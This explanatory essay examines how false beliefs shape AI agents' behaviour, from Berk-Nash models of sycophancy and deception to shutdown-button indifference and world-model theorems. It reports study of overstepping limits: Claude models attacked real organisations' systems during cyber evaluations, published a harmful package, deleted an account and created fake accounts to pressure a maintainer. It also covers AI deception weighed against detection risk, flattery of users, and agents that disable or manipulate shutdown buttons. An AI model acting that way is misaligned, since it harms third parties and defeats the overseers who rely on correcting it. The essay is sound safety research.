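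Xu and colleagues also use a broader concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability, which covers agents whose behavior never stabilizes. To find the rationalizable actions, we start with all possible actions and keep only those that are the best choice under some model fitted to a mixture of the starting actions. We repeat this with the remaining actions until we can remove no more. Xu and colleagues call an AI system safe if no unsafe action remains.

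### Why an agent may go on flattering users

Suppose users with a mistaken view approve of 60 percent of answers that agree with them and 80 percent of answers that correct them. The agent's only goal is approval, so it would always correct these users if it knew these figures.

The agent in *Epistemic Traps* cannot represent these figures. It assumes that users approve of agreement with some probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ. It can believe that users like agreement or that they like accuracy, but not that they usually approve of both. If it agrees in a share s of its answers, the best-fitting value is

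θ = s × 0.6 + (1 − s) × 0.2,

where 0.2 is the share of corrections that users dislike.

| Share of answers that agree | Approval expected for agreeing | Approval expected for correcting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% | Agree |
| 90% | 56% | 44% | Agree |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | Correct |
| 0% | 20% | 80% | Correct |

An agent that always agrees gets the 60 percent approval it expects. It infers that corrections would get 40 percent, so it never tries one and never learns that they would get 80 percent. Always correcting users is just as stable, so the outcome depends on where the agent starts.

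Trying a few corrections would not be enough. In the second row, a tenth of the agent's answers are corrections and users approve of 80 percent of them, yet the agent expects them to approve of only 44 percent. This is because it fits one number to both kinds of answer, and most of its data come from agreeing. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) makes the general point that a Berk-Nash belief only has to fit the data better than the alternatives, even if the data contradict it.

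When users rarely approve of either answer, the agent may keep switching between them. If users approve of 20 percent of agreements and 40 percent of corrections, an agent that has always agreed expects 80 percent approval for corrections and starts correcting. After enough corrections, it expects 60 percent approval for agreeing and switches back.

Under the false model, honesty is the only rationalizable action when users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreements. For an agent with accurate beliefs, honesty is guaranteed whenever users approve of corrections more often than agreements. Xu and colleagues conclude that the false model makes honesty much harder to guarantee. In a square plot of all possible pairs of approval rates, the region where honesty is certain shrinks from half of the square to a quarter.

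However, the region where sycophancy is certain shrinks by the same amount. If the approval rates were 80 percent for agreeing and 60 percent for correcting, an accurate approval-seeker would always flatter. The agent with the false model could start out honest, infer that agreeing would get only 40 percent approval, and stay honest. The false belief therefore doesn't favor sycophancy in itself. Where users prefer flattery, an agent that wants approval will flatter because of its goal, and more accurate beliefs would only make it do so more reliably.

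The account of hallucination uses the same mathematics, but the agent chooses between a fluent falsehood and a less polished truth instead of between agreement and correction. It treats fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of one scale.

### Getting stuck without a misspecified model

An agent can get stuck even when its set of models is correctly specified. If it estimated the two approval rates separately but assumed, without trying it, that correction would get 50 percent, it would still prefer agreeing, which gets 60 percent. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove that an agent can stay stuck even if it cares about the future and so has a reason to experiment.

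One of their applications is a seller who learns about demand from its sales at the prices it charges. Suppose average sales are really 100 − 10 × price, but the seller believes they are 150 − 30 × price. If its goods cost nothing to make, its best price under this belief is $2.50, and it expects to sell 75 units. At that price it does sell 75 on average, since 100 − 25 = 75. It earns $187.50 and sees nothing wrong, although a price of $5 would earn $250.

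This seller considers the true demand line possible and updates its beliefs correctly. It values information and will sometimes charge a different price to get some. But each experiment reduces profit, and as the seller becomes more certain, the information it could gain is no longer worth the lost profit. Kaji and colleagues show that a seller who starts out confident and close to such a false belief will very probably stay near it, unless it is infinitely patient. They note that outside data or compulsory experiments could change this.

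### Deception and the risk of detection

In Xu and colleagues' model of deception, the false belief is about risk. In the version they tested, an agent earns 10 for honesty and 100 for successful deception, but loses 100 if its overseers detect the deception. If the risk of detection is r, deception has an expected value of 100(1 − r) − 100r = 100 − 200r, which is more than 10 when r is below 0.45.

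The agent can only assign the risk a value within a fixed range. If it tries deception, it adopts the value in that range closest to the true risk. The table shows what happens when the true risk is 0.9, which gives deception a true expected value of −80.

| Agent | Range of risks it can believe | Belief after trying deception | Expected value of deceiving again | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
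| Overconfident | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 | Always deceives |
| Conflicted | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | −20 | Stops, but may start again |
| Pessimistic | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | −80 | Never deceives |

The overconfident agent will not learn to stop, no matter how many times it fails. The conflicted agent learns from its failures, but Xu and colleagues call its honesty brittle. While it is honest, it gets no evidence about the risk, so the framework allows it to drift back to an optimistic belief.

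### Tests on six language models

Xu and colleagues tested both accounts on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, all of which newer models have since replaced. They put the last ten choices and scores into each new prompt and treated this history as the model's evidence, without training the models. The experiments included more than 1.5 million choices in total.

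In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree with the claim or correct it. The model was instructed to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1. The experiment covered 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 choices for each, and measured behavior over the last fifth of each run.

The results matched the theory's four regions. All six models were almost always honest when users mostly approved of corrections and disapproved of agreement, and almost always sycophantic in the reverse case. When users approved of both, results varied widely between runs. When they approved of neither, the models switched most often.

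In the deception experiment, models chose between exploiting a security flaw and reporting it, with the payoffs above. Three sets of instructions described the three kinds of agent, and the true risk of detection ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The overconfident agents exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when detection was certain, while the pessimistic agents almost never did, even when there was no risk. The conflicted agents exploited it less often as the risk rose, but many still did to some extent when the risk was above 0.45.

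### Whether false beliefs caused the behavior

The sycophancy results also fit much simpler explanations. Consider a rule that repeats the last choice if the user approved of it and switches otherwise. It involves no beliefs about users at all, yet in the long run it behaves as follows:

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Share of answers that agree | Share of steps with a switch |
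|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In the third row, the rule switches so rarely that many runs would spend their last ten steps on a single answer, some always agreeing and others always correcting. The rule therefore reproduces the honest and sycophantic regions, the wide variation between runs and the frequent switching. An agent with separate estimates for the two answers and a ten-step memory could show much the same pattern.

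A different history could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model is given a record of 80 agreements, 60 of them approved, and 20 corrections, 18 of them approved. An agent with one scale for both would count the 2 corrections that weren't approved in favor of agreeing, set θ to (60 + 2)/100 = 0.62, and agree. An agent with separate estimates would compare 75 percent with 90 percent and correct the user. Researchers could also prompt the model for both probabilities. Xu and colleagues measured only which actions the models chose and how often they switched.

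They describe the instructions as neutral and attribute the failures to a false assumption, acquired in training, that satisfying users means agreeing with them. But the instructions were to pursue users' satisfaction, not the truth. A model can have the accurate belief that the Earth is round, predict correctly that the user will like hearing otherwise, and agree with the user because it is following instructions. Its beliefs are then accurate, but its goal is wrong. As with the measure of bias in the hot mess paper, the behavior alone doesn't show whether the goal or the beliefs are wrong.

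The deception experiment did vary what the models were told about risk, so it comes closer to testing the effect of a belief. However, the overconfident agent was told to put the risk below 10 percent and rarely update, even after failures, so it was following instructions when it kept exploiting the flaw. The agents' goals also differed, because the instructions cast the overconfident agent as a hacker and the pessimistic agent as a cautious security researcher with the instruction "Safety is your highest priority".

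Giving the hacker the pessimistic estimate and the researcher the optimistic one would separate the effects. Raising the penalty for detection from 100 to 10,000 would be another test. Even at a 1 percent risk, exploiting the flaw would then have an expected value of 99 − 100 = −1, so an agent acting on its stated belief should report the flaw. An agent that exploits flaws because it is playing a hacker might still exploit it.

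The conflicted agents provide the best evidence that behavior responded to observed results, because their instructions were the same at every level of risk. But the theory allows both actions for these agents, so almost any intermediate rate of deception would have been consistent with it. The experiments show that consistent choice on a false model could produce behavior like this, and that instructions about risk, combined with a role, can strongly affect what a model does. They do not show that false beliefs cause sycophancy or deception in ordinary use.

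### Making an agent pessimistic on purpose

If a false belief can make a consistent agent dangerous, a different false belief might make it safe. Xu and colleagues propose "Subjective Model Engineering", which means designing an agent so that it cannot form beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. They suggest adding a separate risk-assessing module that can never output a probability of failure below a set minimum. They also suggest training on more examples of failure and caution, or finding and removing the parts of a network that represent a low risk of detection. They tested only the written instructions, not these methods.

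The amount of pessimism needed to keep the agent honest depends on the payoffs. If successful deception had a payoff of 2,000 instead of 100, it would be worthwhile at any risk below 1,990/2,100, or about 95 percent. An agent that believed the risk was 90 percent would expect 0.1 × 2,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 110 from deceiving, against 10 for honesty. Its pessimism would no longer keep it honest, and its goals give it no other reason to be.

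Such a belief would also interfere with legitimate work. If a bank asked the agent how often its alarms detect intruders, the agent would answer at least 90 percent, even if the alarms were broken. A false belief that removes one danger may also create another. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may see no point in resisting shutdown, but it may also see no harm in an attack. In 2026, for example, Claude models attacked real systems while calling them simulated.

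### Acting as if an event could not happen

A subtler approach leaves the agent's beliefs accurate and changes its rewards so that it acts as if they were false. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI next to explosives that a guard can set off if it misbehaves, which gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong suggests making the explosion depend on a random event that almost always occurs, such as a particular result of a quantum measurement, and correcting the AI's utilities so that it values an explosion and a failure of the explosives equally. If it values an explosion at 0 and a failure at 50, the correction adds 50 to the value of an explosion. The AI then gains nothing by seizing the detonator, even though it knows that the explosives will almost certainly work.

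Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that if an agent cannot influence an event, giving it a constant reward whenever the event happens leads to the same behavior as convincing it that the event is impossible. For example, an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever else happens, will accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $99 on heads, because the loss doesn't change its reward. An agent certain of tails would accept too. An observer who saw only the bets could not tell a false belief from an unusual set of values, the same difficulty that arose with Savage's theorem.

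Their main example shows the method working well. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink and later earns a reward for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Staff check the age of 1 percent of visitors at random and penalise mistakes. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 per visitor on average, compared with about 0.50 if it judges honestly. The solution is to count its rewards only for visitors the staff check. The robot then acts as if they check everyone, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough. It cannot affect who gets checked, so it cannot exploit this rule.

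### Side effects of ignoring the off switch

A shutdown button is harder, because a capable agent can influence whether people press it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers press the button, and then acts again. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 0, disabling the button subtracts 1, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent's expected value is then 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it. If shutting down were worth 20, the agent would have a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its programmers.

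Their version of utility indifference removes both incentives. When the programmers press the button, the agent receives a correction equal to

(expected utility of normal operation if nobody presses it) − (expected utility of shutting down if somebody does).

Both cases are now worth 10, and disabling the button would reduce this to 9. Soares and colleagues prove that until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will. If somebody presses it, the agent shuts down as intended.

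The first side effect is that the agent makes no effort to keep other machines under control. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it will not make the machines stop when someone presses the button, even if that would take only a minute of extra work and the machines could do great damage during a shutdown. In the same way, someone certain that a building would never catch fire would not pay for an alarm. The correction has the same effect because it compensates the agent for any loss it suffers in a shutdown.

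The second, stranger side effect is that the agent can gain by controlling when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent gets utility 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility of normal operation, given that the button isn't pressed, would be 10. The correction gives the agent this same amount when the arm presses the button after tails, so building the arm is worth 10 however the coin lands.

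An agent that believed nothing could press the button would expect the arm to fail, so it would see no point in building it. The equivalence Armstrong and O'Rourke proved does not apply here, because the arm lets the agent influence the event. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent without access to its button might plan to do something destructive after every disappointment to make people shut it down. It might also try to change programmers who were likely to shut it down after good news.

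They suggest that a different way of reasoning about the effects of actions might prevent this second problem, but they consider the neglect of other machines harder to fix. They add that Armstrong's version, which he developed further in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), avoids this neglect but still makes the agent act on incorrect probabilities and take bad gambles. The coin bet that risks $99 to win $1 is one such gamble.

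In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that ignores certain probabilities instead of acting on false ones. The agent would have preferences only between courses of events of equal length, an application of the preference gaps he defends against the money-pump argument. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, this agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. It could know exactly how likely a shutdown was, but that knowledge would give it no reason to prevent one, or to save its work sooner when a shutdown became more likely.

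## Whether pursuing goals well requires accurate beliefs

An agent can be badly wrong about a probability and lose nothing, as long as the probability doesn't affect its goals, but an agent that has to succeed at many different goals has less room for error. Two theorems from Google DeepMind make this precise, and they are the strongest argument that capable agents must have accurate beliefs. Their proofs start from an agent that achieves its goals and derive what it must have learned, whereas the money-pump argument starts from an agent that never accepts a sure loss.

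### Adapting when the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that makes a single decision in an environment where some variables cause others. The environment can change, for instance when someone fixes a variable at a particular value, and the agent knows what has changed. They proved that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, its choices reveal the causal relationships, and their probabilities, among all the variables that influence its utility.

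For example, an agent might decide whether to send a mechanic to a pump. The mechanic costs 2 and prevents a loss of 10 if the pump has broken down, so the agent should send one when the probability of a breakdown is above 0.2. Breakdowns and alarms usually occur together, and records of both can't show whether breakdowns set off the alarm or the alarm somehow damages the pump. A drill can reveal which of these the agent believes. If someone sets off the alarm by hand, an agent that thinks breakdowns cause alarms ignores it, an agent that thinks alarms cause breakdowns sends the mechanic, and only the agent with the correct belief chooses optimally.

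An observer can infer probabilities from how an optimal agent acts when situations are mixed at random. Suppose heavy rain gives the pump a 10 percent chance of breaking down, and a saboteur breaks the pump with probability q, with heavy rain otherwise. The chance of a breakdown is q + (1 − q) × 0.1, which reaches 0.2 when q is 1/9. An optimal agent starts sending mechanics at that point, and an observer who finds the point can work backward to the 10 percent.

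A nearly optimal agent has an approximately correct model. When its losses are small, the error in the model grows in proportion to them, and the model may omit weak causes. The result also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much the agent's utility varies but not its average. A bigger restriction is that the agent's decision must not change the variables that determine its utility, which excludes most agents that act over time. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to such agents.

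### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that take many steps. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state, and does not choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

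The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ means that for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine every transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A gate that is either open or closed shows how the recovery works. Pressing a button opens a closed gate with probability 0.7 and always closes an open one, while waiting changes nothing. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. If it presses the button first, the gate must then open on at most k of the next 10 attempts. If it waits first, the gate must open on more than k of them. The agent's first move shows which outcome it considers more likely.

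| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Wait |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Wait |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Press |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Press |

The best choice changes at k = 7, so an observer estimates the probability as 7/10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make the choice change at k = 7.

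An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose any option that is at least half as likely to succeed as the best one. It may therefore press at k = 6, since 35 percent is more than half of 65 percent, but not at k = 5, since 15 percent is less than half of 85 percent. Its choice can first change at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. A goal with 10 attempts has a depth of 21, and the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 0.2. With 1,000 attempts, the maximum error falls to 0.02. Even an agent that succeeds half as often as it could must have a good model if it keeps up that rate on very long goals.

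Suppose an agent wrongly believes the gate opens 30 percent of the time. If it chooses consistently, its choice changes at k = 3, and the observer recovers its belief of 0.3. But at k = 3 the agent aims for at most 3 openings, which happens about 1 percent of the time, when it could have aimed for more than 3 and succeeded 99 percent of the time. It therefore fails the theorem's requirement. Richens and colleagues point out that if we assume only that the agent chooses well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. An observer can therefore work out what an agent believes from its consistent choices, but needs the agent's success to guarantee that the belief is accurate.

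The researchers tried the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find an existing model but doesn't test whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

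The theorem also does not show that an agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right move for every goal and history would satisfy it, because an observer could recover the probabilities from the table. The theorem is still stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues explain that a controller that takes the same action in every state would count as containing a model under the older theorem.

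*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent that randomises must still have learned its environment if its failure rate is below one half, although the guarantee on the error is weaker. The result also extends to agents that see only part of the state. The new proof uses simpler goals, with only two alternatives, whereas the goal in the gate example has 1,024, one for each possible order of successes and failures in 10 attempts.

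### Errors the theorems allow

An agent with a narrow goal can do great harm even if its model of the world is poor. An agent whose only job is to free disk space has to know that deleting files frees space, but it can do the job perfectly while wrongly believing that every file has a backup. It would need accurate beliefs about backups only if it also had to do something that depended on them, such as restoring the files.

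Short-sighted agents can know even less. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues goals only for the next step, its choices put no limits on what the transition probabilities could be, even if all those choices are optimal. To open the gate in one move, the agent has to know that pressing works better than waiting, but it doesn't need to know whether pressing works 70 percent of the time or 20 percent.

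Testing an agent on goals can also miss false beliefs about rare events. Suppose each press has a one in a thousand chance of injuring someone, and we test the agent with goals about the number of injuries in 100 presses. There is about a 90 percent chance of no injuries, so "at most k" is always a better bet than "more than k". An agent that thinks injuries are impossible therefore makes the best choice every time. People may care about the risk of injury more than about anything else the gate does.

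Perhaps the most important gap is that an agent can know how the world works and still be wrong about its current situation. For example, it could know exactly what a command does on a test machine and on a real one, and still mistake one for the other. The 2024 and 2025 theorems don't rule this out, because the first assumes the agent knows what has changed and the second assumes it sees the full state. Cifuentes allows for hidden information, but if all states look alike to the agent, an observer can't recover the probabilities from its choices.

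Beliefs recovered from an agent's choices may also predict little about its behaviour in a new setting. An agent that gives the gate a 66 percent chance of opening and one that gives it 73 percent make the same choices in the table above, but they would choose differently if offered a job worth taking only when that chance is above 70 percent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives general limits of this kind for agents guided by a model of the world.

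### Scoring behavior against a goal

If success requires accurate beliefs, an agent could fail because it has a false belief or because it pursues the goal weakly. Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness itself, but most of their measures don't reliably distinguish between these causes.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict the system's decisions if we suppose that it pursues a given goal with some level of skill, and is otherwise as random as possible, than if we suppose that it acts completely at random. The score is the average gain in the log probability assigned to the system's actual decisions, at whichever level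 of skill predicts them best.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right, each half of the time. If the mouse moves toward the cheese in a share x of trials, the score is

ln 2 + x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

They calculate it for a mouse that always finds the cheese and one that finds it 80 percent of the time. Adding two mice with false beliefs shows what the measure misses:

| Mouse | Moves toward the cheese | Score |
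|---|---|---|
| Knows where the cheese is | 100% | 0.69 |
| Knows, but goes the wrong way one time in five | 80% | 0.19 |
| Thinks the cheese is always on the left | 50% | 0 |
| Always thinks the cheese is on the opposite side | 0% | 0.69 |

The third mouse wants the cheese as much as the first and does the best it can given what it believes, but it scores zero. The fourth gets the maximum score because the measure also counts reliably missing a target as strong evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives negative scores to results worse than chance. The fourth mouse would then score −0.69 and appear to be avoiding the cheese.

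When researchers don't know a system's goal, they can search for the goal that best predicts its behavior. If they allow any preference about where the mouse ends up, the third mouse scores 0.69, because a desire to be on the left predicts its behavior perfectly. This explains the mouse's behavior by a preference for the left instead of a false belief about cheese. Researchers can exclude preferences about the system's own actions from the search, which avoids Shah's objection that any behavior maximizes some utility.

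In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that optimal agents scored lower on the stated goal when a larger target area made it easier to reach, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. They treat the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a low score doesn't prove that a system lacks goals.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The mouse example supports part of that criticism, because the mice's scores depend on which variables the researchers choose. But researchers who state their choices can still compare agents on the same terms, as long as they also check what the agents believe.

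### Training a classifier to recognize goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that is easier to compute. They generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it gives a new policy a probability of 0.8 of coming from the second group, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A stricter version uses rewards that are zero almost everywhere, so only a policy that accounts for distant rewards will do well.

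The main test used 10,000 small environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Higher-scoring policies did so less and kept more states within reach.

The effect of a false belief on this score should depend on what the belief is about. A robot that wrongly thinks a door is unlocked may keep pushing it and go nowhere, which looks random. A robot that wrongly thinks its parcel is in a particular room may take the shortest route there, which is nearly optimal behavior for a reward in that room. The classifier checks only whether the behavior fits some reward, so the second robot can still score high.

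Xu and Rivera also adapted the idea to Llama-2-7B, a now-obsolete open language model. They trained some copies on every token of the answers to math problems and others on one random token per answer, as a rough counterpart to frequent and rare rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activity could still distinguish the two kinds of training on a second set of problems. The training therefore left a recognizable trace, but this is weak evidence about goals. A model's false beliefs about the world also need not affect the result.

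### Abilities a model does not use

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues take a model's limits into account. They ask how much of its ability a model uses when it pursues a goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent, but the model may measure as often as it likes. The researchers had each model estimate a block's height as a separate task, then simulated the towers it would build if its errors were the same size as in that task.

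If random towers average 15 centimeters, a model that measures well enough to average 17 but averages only 16 scores 0.5. A second model that measures poorly, and could average no more than 16, scores 1 for the same towers. Its false beliefs about the blocks don't lower its score, because it measures just as poorly when measuring is its only task.

A false belief does lower the score if it arises only in the larger task, as happened here. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when they had to build something afterward. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. Three of its readings must have been wrong, because they were above 10 centimeters. The model had already shown the ability it needed to correct its beliefs about the heights, but an observer who saw only the tower might blame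 those beliefs.

Even so, the low score has more than one possible explanation. A model might falsely believe that one measurement is accurate enough. Or, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, developers may have trained models to finish quickly, which gives them a second goal that competes with accuracy. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

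The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. All these models are now old. The test also covers only the goal in the instructions, so a model pursuing some other goal could get a low score.

### Scoring an agent against its own map

A more direct solution is to find out what the agent believes and judge its actions by those beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The model could see a whole grid with walls and had to cross it to reach a goal square. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason.

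The probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. The decoded maps were blurry, with weak information about walls, but they usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. Measured against the real grid, all of these mistakes would count as poor pursuit of the goal, but more than half may have been sensible moves based on a wrong map.

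This figure may be too high, because chance would produce some of the matches. There are only four possible moves, and on an open grid two of them are often equally good. The share was 88.4 percent on grids with few walls and 37.4 percent in mazes, where chance matches are less likely. The decoded map is also an imperfect copy of whatever the model uses. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to move the goal or the model itself, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They do not claim to have shown that the map causes the moves.

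The study also found behavior that a wrong map doesn't explain. When the researchers added a useless key to the grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of attempts. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could mean it believes the key will be useful, or it could be drawn to keys regardless of their use. Telling the model just before it moves that no door needs a key could help distinguish these explanations.

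Another recent test, the Functional Intentionality Test by Chiappetta and Mahari, puts more weight on persistence. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it, the test rates, among other things, whether a system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A false belief would not necessarily lower that rating, since the pizza drone with the faulty map had a stable goal.

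## Claude models that attacked real systems while calling them simulated

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Some of the models described these systems as simulated while attacking them. Their situation resembles the earlier example of an agent deciding whether to run a command on a machine that may be real. We could set that agent's belief and the weight it gave to harm, but investigators had to infer both from what the Claude models wrote and did.

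The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information, the "flag", on another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic found three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a fourth in August.

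| Model | What it did | What it said about the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and deleted a user's account | Real, but part of the exercise | The model lost access |
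| An internal research model | Entered an outside company's system after its own target had shut down | Simulated, until it recognized a real company's name | The model stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | The run reached its length limit |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to quit failed because of a fault in the test software.

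The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident in its own tests. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately turned on internet access for these tests. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

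### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic attributed its three incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Because the models had acted on that belief and done what the exercise asked, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models correspond to the agent in the earlier example that counts harm as a loss of 100 but believes there is only a 5 percent chance that the machine is real.

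The July report already contained a detail that fits this account poorly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry, partly by reasoning that the year shown on the systems, 2026, was a sign of staging, although that was the correct year.

AISI was more cautious about its own incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers saying they were unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

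By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its full assessment, published in September, Anthropic called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It also admitted that the July report should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

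Biased reasoning and recklessness affect different parts of a decision. Biased reasoning makes beliefs less accurate, because the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Recklessness is about how the model acts on its beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. An agent can have both faults, and the September experiments were meant to measure how much each contributed.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

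Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of the real internet. It showed the outputs from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the history, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model clearly labeled the output as real for only about 1 percent of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation for 72 percent and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

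The two figures come from different tasks. The copies had to answer a question, while the model in the run commented only when it chose to. But this difference can't explain most of the gap, because when the model in the run did take a view, it said "real" less than 2 percent of the time.

The model in the run also had a reason for doubt that the copies lacked, because it had read in its prompt that there was no internet access. Suppose it started with a 1 percent probability that the internet was real, and each output was twice as likely if the system was real as if it was simulated. If the outputs were independent, seven would raise the odds from 1:99 to 128:99, or a probability of 56 percent, and the run had more than 1,800 actions. But the outputs were not independent, because a simulation good enough to imitate one website could probably imitate the next, so an agent with accurate beliefs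 might have updated much more slowly.

The model should not have updated in the wrong direction, though. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though it had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real. Late in the run, the model's history grew too long and software replaced it with a summary, after which the share jumped to about 40 percent. Evidently, the model's answers depended heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning it could see.

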